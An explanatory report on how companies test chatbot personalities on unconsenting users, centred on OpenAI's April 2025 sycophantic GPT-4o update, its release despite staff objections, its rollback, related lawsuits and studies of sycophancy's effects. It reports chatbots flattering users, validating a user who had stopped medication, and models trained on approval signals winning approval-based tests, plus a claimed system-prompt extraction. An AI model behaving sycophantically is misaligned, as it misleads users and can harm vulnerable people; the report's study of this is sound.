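# Testing chatbot personalities on live users: consent, ethical review and disclosure

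## What is a live test of a chatbot's personality?

A live test of a chatbot's personality is a trial in which a company changes the manner of the chatbot's replies to some users and records how they respond. These people are using the chatbot for their own purposes, such as drafting a letter or talking over a bad day, and the company seldom tells them that their version differs from other users'. The usual form is the A/B test, which assigns users at random to two or more versions and compares what they do. Companies have long used A/B tests to compare page layouts and button colours on websites. With a chatbot, they can use the same method to vary how warmly it addresses someone who is upset, or how readily it tells users they are wrong.

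Meta, the owner of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, has published an unusually full account of such tests. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company refined the model behind its AI characters, which users create and chat with for entertainment and social connection. After a public launch in July 2024, the team released eight successive versions and ran a seven-day A/B test on each. The team wanted to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much they used them. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement.

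### Personality, persona and sycophancy

Personality here means the stable traits of a chatbot's replies, such as warmth, humour, formality and readiness to disagree. It does not imply that the chatbot has an inner life. A persona is a narrower concept, a named or described character that someone has set the chatbot to present, such as a patient Latin tutor called Marcus. Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support.

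In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot that her manager criticised her in a meeting and that she has drafted a resignation email, and asks whether it reads well. A brisk version of the chatbot answers, "The email is clear. You mention no other job, so wait a day before sending it." A warm version answers, "That sounds like a rotten afternoon, and I can see why you want out. The email is clear. Sleep on it, though, since you haven't mentioned another job." Both versions give the same advice, and only the personality differs. If the warm version had ended with "It's a brave email, and you should send it tonight", the reply would have been sycophantic, because nothing she wrote supports that verdict.

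Companies can measure a personality trait, such as sycophancy, in users' conversations. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people sought personal guidance. According to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in May 2026, the classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, keep its position when challenged, give proportionate praise and speak frankly. It detected sycophancy in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

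In practice, a chatbot's manner may be harder to separate from the content of its replies than the resignation example suggests. An OpenAI help page tells ChatGPT users that a personality changes only how the chatbot communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. Yet the sample replies on the same page differ in more than tone. Asked whether a person could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, the "Efficient" personality starts with "Possible but limited" and the "Candid" one with "not really". That difference is unimportant in an answer about raccoons, but a similar one could matter with the resignation email.

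### How a company sets a chatbot's manner

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. This first stage of training produces a base model, which can continue almost any text in almost any voice. The company then has three main ways to give the model a consistent personality.

One way to change a chatbot's personality is to train the model further on example replies. Willison, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it takes the base model and trains it on a broad set of ideal responses. Each round adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that replies like the examples become more likely, and training on chatty examples makes the model chatty. A model can also produce the examples itself. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces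 a description of this by Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic. In her description, researchers write down a trait, and the model generates questions that bear on it, answers them, and ranks its own answers by how well they fit the trait. Lambert calls this character training and says that as of mid-2026 the public literature had barely explored it.

A reward signal works differently, by scoring replies that the model has already written. To build one, people compare pairs of replies and mark the better of each pair. A second model, the reward model, then learns to give every reply a score *r* such that the gap between two scores predicts the human choice:

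P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two replies score equally, people should prefer each half the time, and if reply A scores one point higher, they should prefer it about 73% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards replies that scored well. Training can also draw on users' behaviour. Nie and colleagues at Meta trained models to predict whether a user would carry on chatting within ten minutes, or would react with a thumbs-up. They decided against using these predictions as direct rewards, partly because people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so the signal favours flattery. Instead, they used the predictions only to help rank candidate replies for the training examples.

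The third way, which needs no training, is to use a system prompt, a written instruction that the company places before each conversation, usually out of the user's sight. OpenAI used one to instruct ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor to a human" (*Where the goblins came from*, 2026). Companies can change prompts easily and quickly, but the resulting personalities are less stable. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues trained eleven personas, including a humorous, a deeply caring and a malevolent one, into three openly available models. The trained characters held up better than prompted ones when users tried to talk the model out of them.

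None of these methods is precise. The goblins in OpenAI's title began appearing, along with gremlins, in the metaphors of successive models. OpenAI traced much of this to the reward used to train the Nerdy personality, which tended to give higher scores to replies that mentioned such creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the mentions increased at nearly the same relative rate without that prompt. A company testing one change in a chatbot's manner may therefore also be testing others it has not noticed.

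### How an A/B test works

The company first chooses the versions to test. The simplest test compares the current chatbot, which serves as the control, with a candidate that differs from it in some known way. Each version, together with the users who receive it, is an arm of the experiment.

Software then assigns users to arms at random, which makes the arms alike on average in everything except the version, including traits nobody measured. If users picked their own version, lonelier people might choose the warm one, and any difference in behaviour could be due to their loneliness rather than the version. Meta typically gave each arm 10% of its traffic, a compromise between speed, risk and statistical precision. On a service with five million users, that would be half a million people per arm.

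The company chooses its measures before looking at any results. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. Meta's two main metrics both measured engagement. "Breadth" is the share of days in the week on which a user engaged, averaged across all users in that arm of the test. "Depth" is the average amount of use among those who engaged at all. Depth is less reliable than breadth because a version that draws in many light users will lower the average even if nobody uses the product less.

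When the week is over, analysts calculate the lift, which is the percentage by which the candidate's average exceeds the control's. They report it with a confidence interval to show how much of the difference could be chance. Meta's eleventh version had a lift of 4.47% in breadth and 18.2% in depth, while its twelfth had a lift of 0.05% in breadth and −2.9% in depth.

The last step is to decide whether to release the candidate to everyone, rework it or drop it. Over Meta's fifteen versions, seven of them from before the launch, the share of the chatbot's replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%.

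Laboratory checks could in principle replace live tests and would put no user in an experiment, but they predict users' behaviour badly. *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) describes a common gap in which an update passes thorough offline benchmarks and then shows no gain in a live A/B test. On prompts from real users, for example, the reward model scored replies from Meta's twelfth version higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50 to 65%, but engagement fell. Tone is especially hard to judge in the laboratory. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mention tone and conversational flow among the problems that "don't always show up in benchmarks".

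### What a rise in return visits can show

Suppose a company gives 100,000 randomly chosen users its current chatbot and another 100,000 a warmer version. The next day, 40,000 people in the first group (40.0%) and 40,600 in the second (40.6%) come back. The gain is 0.6 percentage points, a lift of 1.5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.0 points, so the company can be fairly confident that the warmer version caused more people to return. With only 10,000 people in each group, the same percentages would give an interval from about −0.8 to 2.0 points, which includes zero, so the company couldn't tell whether the warmer version had any effect on returns. Companies care about differences this small because, for a service with ten million daily users, 0.6 points means 60,000 more people coming back the next day.

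The number doesn't measure whether anyone is better off. One person returns because the chatbot helped her through a quarrel with her sister and she has a new problem to discuss. Another returns because it praised his screenplay and he wants more praise. The metric counts them the same way, and a man who doesn't come back because he got a complete answer counts as a loss. The number is also a net figure, so the 600 extra people could be 1,600 whom the warmth attracted minus 1,000 whom it put off.

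OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats users returning daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful, and adds that spending less time in it often means it worked. Both can be true, since a person can make short, useful visits every day. But OpenAI cannot use a next-day return rate to distinguish that person from someone who has formed a habit they would rather not have. It would need another measure, such as asking a sample of users a month later whether they took the chatbot's advice and how it turned out.

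### What an A/B test is not

Several other practices put new versions in front of users, and it is easy to take them for A/B tests.

Sometimes a chatbot shows two replies to the same message and asks the user which is better. Google does this in AI Studio, its tool for developers. ChatGPT does this too, with a notice that the user is giving feedback on a new version, according to *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum. The user who posted it resented the unpaid work and deleted the chat whenever the question appeared. In these comparisons, users at least know that a comparison is going on, and the company learns which reply they say they prefer. In an A/B test, each user normally sees one version, and the company watches how they behave. The two methods can overlap, since OpenAI includes side-by-side preferences among the measures in its A/B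 tests.

In a staged rollout, the company has already decided to release a version and gives it to users in batches. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* reported that GPT-5.1, which OpenAI advertised as more enjoyable to talk to, went to paying users first and then gradually to everyone. Paying users differ from other users in too many ways for a clean comparison. But if a company picks the first batch at random and compares it with the people still waiting, the rollout is an A/B test. Users see no difference between a staged rollout and an A/B test.

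An opt-in trial recruits volunteers who know they are trying something unfinished. This resolves much of the concern about consent but makes the results less accurate, because people who volunteer for early versions are seldom typical users.

Personality settings let users choose how a chatbot talks to them. ChatGPT offers presets such as "Friendly" and "Cynical", and OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. Someone who picks "Cynical" knows what they asked for and can undo it. The company, however, sets the default. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. This was a release, and the announcement mentioned no comparison group. The change reached everyone who had never opened the settings menu.

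### Research on people

In the ordinary sense, research on people means studying them systematically to learn something that applies beyond the individuals involved. It includes changing something in their situation to see what happens. Legal definitions are narrower, and whether they cover a company's product test is a separate question.

Informed consent is a person's voluntary agreement to take part, after the researchers have explained what will happen and what the risks are. It assumes that the person can refuse, or leave later, without penalty.

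An ethics committee reviews a study's plan before the study starts and can demand changes or refuse permission. It weighs the risks to participants against what researchers may learn, and checks how they will ask for consent. In the United States, it is called an institutional review board, or IRB.

University researchers who vary a chatbot's personality routinely obtain ethical approval and participants' consent. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 60 people use eight sliders to adjust a chatbot's personality while they talked to it about stress, a nightmare and a difficult team. The researchers had screened these scenarios for anything traumatic, and the university's ethics committee had approved the study. Every participant read an information sheet, signed a consent form and received £9 for about an hour. The MIT Media Lab obtained IRB approval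 for a four-week trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT. One aim of the trial was to learn how the model's personality affects users' well-being.

Meta's tests varied the same kind of thing on far more people. Nie and colleagues describe substantial safety and privacy measures, including automatic classifiers, adversarial testing before each release and filters for identifying details, but these do not include asking users for consent. A university would have required its staff to get a committee's permission before running the study that way, yet a user may be just as upset whether a university or a company runs it. What protection does a company owe people when it varies how a chatbot treats them in order to learn how they react?

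## What happened when OpenAI tested a more agreeable ChatGPT in 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI tested several candidate updates to ChatGPT on a small share of its users, then gave everyone the one those users responded to best. The update, a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model, flattered people and encouraged them in bad decisions, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of what happened.

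The two fuller accounts are OpenAI's post of 2 May 2025 and Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). The reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some with the company's approval and others on condition of anonymity. The accounts agree on the outline of events but differ on how clearly staff had seen the problem before the release.

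### How OpenAI reviewed an update

OpenAI describes four kinds of check. Offline evaluations score the model's answers to fixed sets of prompts, without involving users, and cover mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. In "vibe checks", experienced staff talk to the model at length and judge whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but in April 2025 the ones that could do so dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but its launch process had no test for sycophancy.

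The remaining check was an A/B test on a small number of users, in which OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Neither account includes the number of users, the length of the test or the size of the differences between versions.

OpenAI ran its safety checks before the A/B test, so users in the test received a model that had undergone some review. The timing of the vibe check is less clear. OpenAI lists it before the A/B test, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe it as a later step. If they are right, users were talking to the new personality before the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone had assessed it.

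### How the update became sycophantic

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's engineers often test such changes separately and then merge them into one model. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. To see how this could happen, suppose, with made-up numbers, that the existing rewards score a frank reply 3 points above a flattering one, and that adding the thumbs signal and making some other change each cut that lead by 2 points. Either change alone leaves the frank reply 1 point ahead, so training still favours it, but both together put the flattering reply 1 point ahead. Testing each change separately would not reveal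 the problem.

OpenAI said the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company also found that memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation, that the training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

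The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin as saying that the update launched with a system prompt that had unintended effects. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker claimed to have extracted that prompt, which supposedly included the instruction to "match the user's vibe".

OpenAI also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings both to train the model and to judge it in the A/B test. A model trained to win approval will do well in a test that measures approval, whether or not its advice has improved.

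### The test, the objection and the release

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many slightly different versions of the update. They chose the few that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and gave those to some users in an A/B test. The standout was a version staff called HH. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate of return had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

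The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH. A member of the team told the reporters HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway.

OpenAI has confirmed that it had to decide whether to withhold the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and that it launched the update because users in the test had responded well. It said this was "the wrong call". But it also wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Some had worried more about a change in tone and style, and some had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

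That is hard to reconcile with a Slack channel about sycophancy, unless the channel was separate from the formal testing. The difference matters because a manager can more easily excuse overriding vague unease than a named fault that the model was already supposed to avoid under the Model Spec. Both accounts come from interested parties. OpenAI was explaining an embarrassment a week after it happened, and the employees were recalling, months later, a dispute in which some of them had turned out to be right.

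The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted examples of absurd praise. ChatGPT told one user who was mocking it that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential. Georgetown Law cites a more alarming exchange, in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took around 24 hours.

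OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to a version from late March that staff called GG, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The company described it as an earlier version "with more balanced behavior", but GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic in a post quoted by Nolan (2025) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality*. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company did not introduce a default model that was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking until it released GPT-5 in August.

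### Bad measurement, bad judgment or a quick repair?

OpenAI largely blames its testing, saying that its offline evaluations were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy and that its A/B tests lacked the signals to show it. Nolan quotes a related guess that Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, made while the rollback was under way. Piper compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the old Coca-Cola in taste tests and then angered customers. She suggested that users may prefer a flattering answer when they compare two replies, but tire of flattery when every answer contains it.

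This would explain the side-by-side preferences, but it fits the return rate less well. If users had tired of HH during the test, they should have come back less often, but four employees said they came back more. The test may have been too short for users to tire of the flattery. Most users may also simply have liked HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute the backlash to OpenAI's "most vocal users", who may not have resembled the people in the test. Some people valued GPT-4o's warmth for a long time. When OpenAI retired the model in February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of users had begged Altman to keep it. If most users liked HH, the A/B test measured their preference correctly, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat that preference as sufficient reason for release.

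The measures were also unsuited to finding rare but serious harm. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a test group of 100,000 users, that would be 70 people. If a new version raised the number to 105, a company counting such cases would probably notice, because chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but the increase would not be visible in the average return rate. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

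Better measures would have helped, but OpenAI did not need them to delay the release. Willison thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. The company had already written a rule against sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022. When the Model Behavior team objected, OpenAI could have held HH back for a week and looked for the problem. In its defence, nobody outside the company knows how often expert testers had disliked earlier updates that turned out well. If this happened often, ignoring their objections would be more understandable. Even so, bad judgment explains the release better than bad measurement does, since on both accounts the decision-makers were warned but relied on the user data instead.

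To its credit, OpenAI withdrew the update faster than most manufacturers could recall a faulty product from hundreds of millions of people. It softened the update's effects about two days after the rollout finished and reversed the update soon afterwards. It then published an unusually candid explanation, which Willison likened to a good postmortem of a service outage.

But the rollback depended on a public outcry, which a small A/B test is unlikely to produce. People in such a test do not know that their ChatGPT differs from their friends', so they may believe that a flattering reply reflects the quality of their idea. Once everyone had the same version, users could compare screenshots and recognise the pattern. The rollback also could not undo any decisions that people had already made on HH's advice. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed users, after the rollback, that they had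 received flattering replies. University researchers would normally do this in a debriefing, in which they tell participants after a study what was done and why.

### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its post of 2 May OpenAI made several promises about future updates:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
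- It would add evaluations of sycophancy to its launch process.
- It would in some cases run an extra "alpha" phase, in which users who had opted in could try a model before launch.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

None of these promises covered consent to A/B tests or outside review of them. The alpha phase comes closest to consent, because its participants would know they were testing something, but OpenAI proposed it as an addition to its existing tests, which it said it would improve. In its first explanation, the company had also said it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. This might give the public a say in what the default should be, but not in whether OpenAI may test possible defaults on them.

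The promise about announcements has the clearest evidence behind it. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt, even though it only adjusted the model's tone. In May 2026, it gave details of a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) summarised these details, which included 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts than GPT-5.3 Instant and fewer unnecessary follow-up questions in casual advice. In these announcements, OpenAI told users about the releases but not about any tests that came before them.

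The evidence on sycophancy is more about OpenAI's models than about how the company approves releases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that experts agree GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o, and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems. This suggests that OpenAI worked on the problem, but it does not show that a sycophancy evaluation can now stop a release. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. As of late 2026, it is unclear whether OpenAI has run the alpha phase or has ever blocked a launch because of a model's personality.

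The commercial pressure behind the HH decision continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four people with access to OpenAI's Slack. He wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever, and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. A memo linked to the message set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

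Two months later Altman declared a "code red", as Schechner, Jin and Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (2025). Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which summarised their reporting, said he wanted the company to make "better use of user signals". Within six months, the kind of measure on which HH had won was again a company-wide target, and any tester who objected to a popular version would have had to argue against that target. Neither instruction shows that OpenAI broke its promises, since a company can pursue more daily users and still block a sycophantic model.

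### What the lawsuits allege about testing

Several lawsuits over GPT-4o make allegations about how OpenAI tests and releases its models. The most detailed allegations are about the model's original launch in May 2024, almost a year before the HH test.

In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a mother whose 24-year-old daughter died by suicide in July 2025 alleges that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing to one week so it could launch the model a day before a Google announcement. She says GPT-4's testing had taken more than six months. She also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The plaintiff in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes the same allegations in nearly the same words. Because both complaints come from the same legal group, the second adds little independent support.

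Carrier also alleges that the April 2025 update deepened her daughter's attachment to ChatGPT. She cites a reply of 21 April as an example of its more servile tone. OpenAI did not begin the rollout until 24 April, so the reply must have come from an earlier version, unless her daughter was in a test of a new one. Her family cannot tell which without OpenAI's records. Another plaintiff, Jacob Irwin, had used ChatGPT for two years when it "changed dramatically and without warning", he alleges in Tech Justice Law's *Jacob Lee Irwin v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2025).

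In *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global* (2026), filed on 1 June, Florida's attorney general alleges that sycophancy was a feature OpenAI designed to draw users into longer conversations, not an accident, and that Altman personally chooses which features go into production. The employees' account of HH supports neither side completely. None of them described a plan to make the model flatter users, but they said the company released HH after learning that it brought people back more often and hearing from its own specialists that it was too eager to please.

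On 12 June 2026, the attorneys general of 42 states served OpenAI with a subpoena for documents on subjects including user engagement and sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. OpenAI told Tech Times that it took the concerns seriously and intended to engage constructively (*ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe*, 2026). If the documents include the results of the HH test, they could show how many people were in it, how large HH's lead was and who approved the release.

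## Can a change of tone harm the people who receive it?

A change of tone can harm users, at least when it also makes the chatbot agree with them more. In experiments, a single conversation with a chatbot that took people's side made them more certain that they had been right in a quarrel and less willing to reconcile. There is less evidence on warmth without agreement, and some of it is favourable. Researchers know least about the few users who become deluded or dependent, because an experiment of ordinary size includes almost none of them.

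### What one agreeable conversation does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models endorse what users have done or plan to do. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The team also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The models also endorsed the action in 47% of statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

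Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effects of such agreement. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the other, they chatted for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The table shows the difference in average rating between people who received agreement and those who received criticism.

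| Experiment | Participants | Sense of being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral reply | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because people could rely on their own memories, but a full point on a seven-point scale is a lot for one short chat. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after agreement. Nobody followed up to see whether they reconciled.

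Ben Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, objects that none of this shows that using an agreeable chatbot leaves people worse off, because that depends on what they would have done otherwise. Someone who doesn't ask ChatGPT about a quarrel may ask a spouse or a friend, who may side with them even more readily. The 49% figure comes from comparing the models with strangers, such as Reddit users and advice columnists. The less agreeable chatbot wasn't a neutral adviser either. In one experiment, it was instructed to regard the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

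In July 2026 Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a similar point, questioning Cheng and colleagues' human baselines in a letter to Science that the blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes. In their response, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues conceded that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point", because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant and expect a different amount of agreement in each role. Their original article reports that the Reddit result held up against other baselines, including the judgments of paid online workers. But those workers are strangers too, so this doesn't answer Tappin's point about friends.

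Tappin's objection is much weaker when applied to a live test, because the company knows that a user in the agreeable arm would otherwise have received the other version. Tappin accepts that the experiments are well designed to compare a more sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one, and a company makes the same comparison when it assigns users to arms.

His remark about the hostile instructions is harder to answer. The study had no neutral arm, so nobody can tell how much of the one-point gap came from the agreeable chatbot raising people's confidence and how much from the critical one lowering it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that people often took "neutral" replies for approval. Two candidate versions of a commercial chatbot would also differ far less than these two did, so the effect on each person should be smaller, though many more people would be affected.

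Users are poor at noticing sycophancy. Stanford University (2026) reported that participants rated the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as equally objective. One likely reason is that the sycophantic AI usually expressed agreement in neutral, academic-sounding language rather than telling people outright that they were right.

Warning users doesn't seem to help much either. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, recruited 2,800 people and analysed results from 2,610. Participants talked about a real conflict to a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. A quarter saw no label. The others saw one of three banners throughout the chat. The first stated that the chatbot was an AI, the second added that it might validate them even when they were wrong, and the third also said that such validation can damage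 relationships and well-being.

The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any measure. The label about validation lowered people's moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations and their intention to return to it by 0.15, both small shifts, but the advice still influenced them. The same label reduced people's sense of being right by only 0.08 standard deviations and raised their willingness to make amends by 0.06, and chance could explain both differences.

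The experiment does not rule out a modest benefit. The researchers had decided in advance that 0.15 standard deviations was the smallest effect that would matter, and the confidence interval for the sense of being right extended to 0.19. Even so, a company could not assume that a notice about a test version's agreeableness would protect the people who read it. After the experiment, the researchers told every participant that the chatbot's stance had been assigned and was not a real judgment of them.

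### Warmth without agreement

The experiment on warm and neutral replies varied warmth and agreement separately, although companies usually change them together. Its 804 participants read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct, in either a friendly, human-like tone or a flat, machine-like one. Agreement changed how people judged themselves, while warmth made no detectable difference, alone or in combination with agreement. On this evidence, the warm reply to the woman with the resignation email would not harm her as long as the advice stayed the same, but the version that called her email brave and told her to send it would.

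The 804 participants read replies that the researchers had matched for content. In a real product, a change of tone may also change the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in Nature by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. A company that trains a model to be warmer has to check whether the model has also become more likely to agree with users.

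One reply to an imagined dispute also can't show what months of warmth might do. The best evidence on that is a four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran together. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in full. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes with three kinds of conversation. The modes were text, a voice with a neutral, professional manner, and an "engaging" voice, which a system prompt had made more expressive and emotionally responsive. The conversations were open-ended, personal (such as what participants were most grateful for) or impersonal (such as how historical events shaped technology).

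OpenAI took part in this study on very different terms from its A/B tests. The two organisations obtained approval from WCG, an external IRB. Participants gave explicit consent, including to the analysis of their conversations, and received $100 for finishing. The consent form and every survey listed sources of mental health support, and the researchers watched for extreme use but saw none.

After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that people who used the engaging voice ended the month slightly less lonely than text users, by 0.03 on a four-point scale, and slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.11 on a five-point scale. People who used the neutral voice also did better than text users on both measures. These advantages faded among people who used the chatbot longer each day. At high use, people with the neutral voice socialised less than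 text users and reported more problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with life.

A cool tone is therefore not automatically safer. The researchers' classifiers flagged the neutral voice for failing to offer support in 12.6% of its messages, compared with 8.3% for the engaging voice. But the engaging voice ignored signs that the user was uncomfortable or wanted space in 14.2% of messages, compared with 3.2% for text.

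These results have several limitations. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, only 981 completed the study, and anyone who left because the chatbot upset them is missing from the averages. The prompts changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded, so the voices differed in more than tone. The adjustment for time may also hide a harm. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and typed to the text version for 4.4. If warmth hurts some people by keeping them talking longer, a comparison that holds time constant leaves that harm out, and the longer use would count as an improvement on an engagement metric.

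The finding that drew most attention was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, so this part of the study was not an experiment, and lonely people may talk for longer. Jason Phang, an OpenAI researcher on the project, told Platformer that these were "correlations from a preliminary study" (*How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*). A companion study of 4,076 consenting ChatGPT users, also described by Platformer, found a similar pattern and has the same weakness.

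The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) included one in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, an app that offers an artificial friend or partner, or to play word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support on days 7 and 14, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but the difference had gone by day 21.

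This trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, so it could easily have missed an effect as small as those in the OpenAI and MIT study. But it makes a large average effect from three weeks of light use unlikely. People who saw Replika as more human-like reported bigger, mostly good effects on their relationships, though we can't tell from this correlation which came first.

The only data on longer periods are observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented personas, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier social use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being a year later. It did predict continued heavy use, which was associated with slightly lower well-being, but these indirect links were tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. People who used the chatbots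 more also spent less time with others in person, but the data can't show whether chatbot use replaced that time or filled time they were already spending alone.

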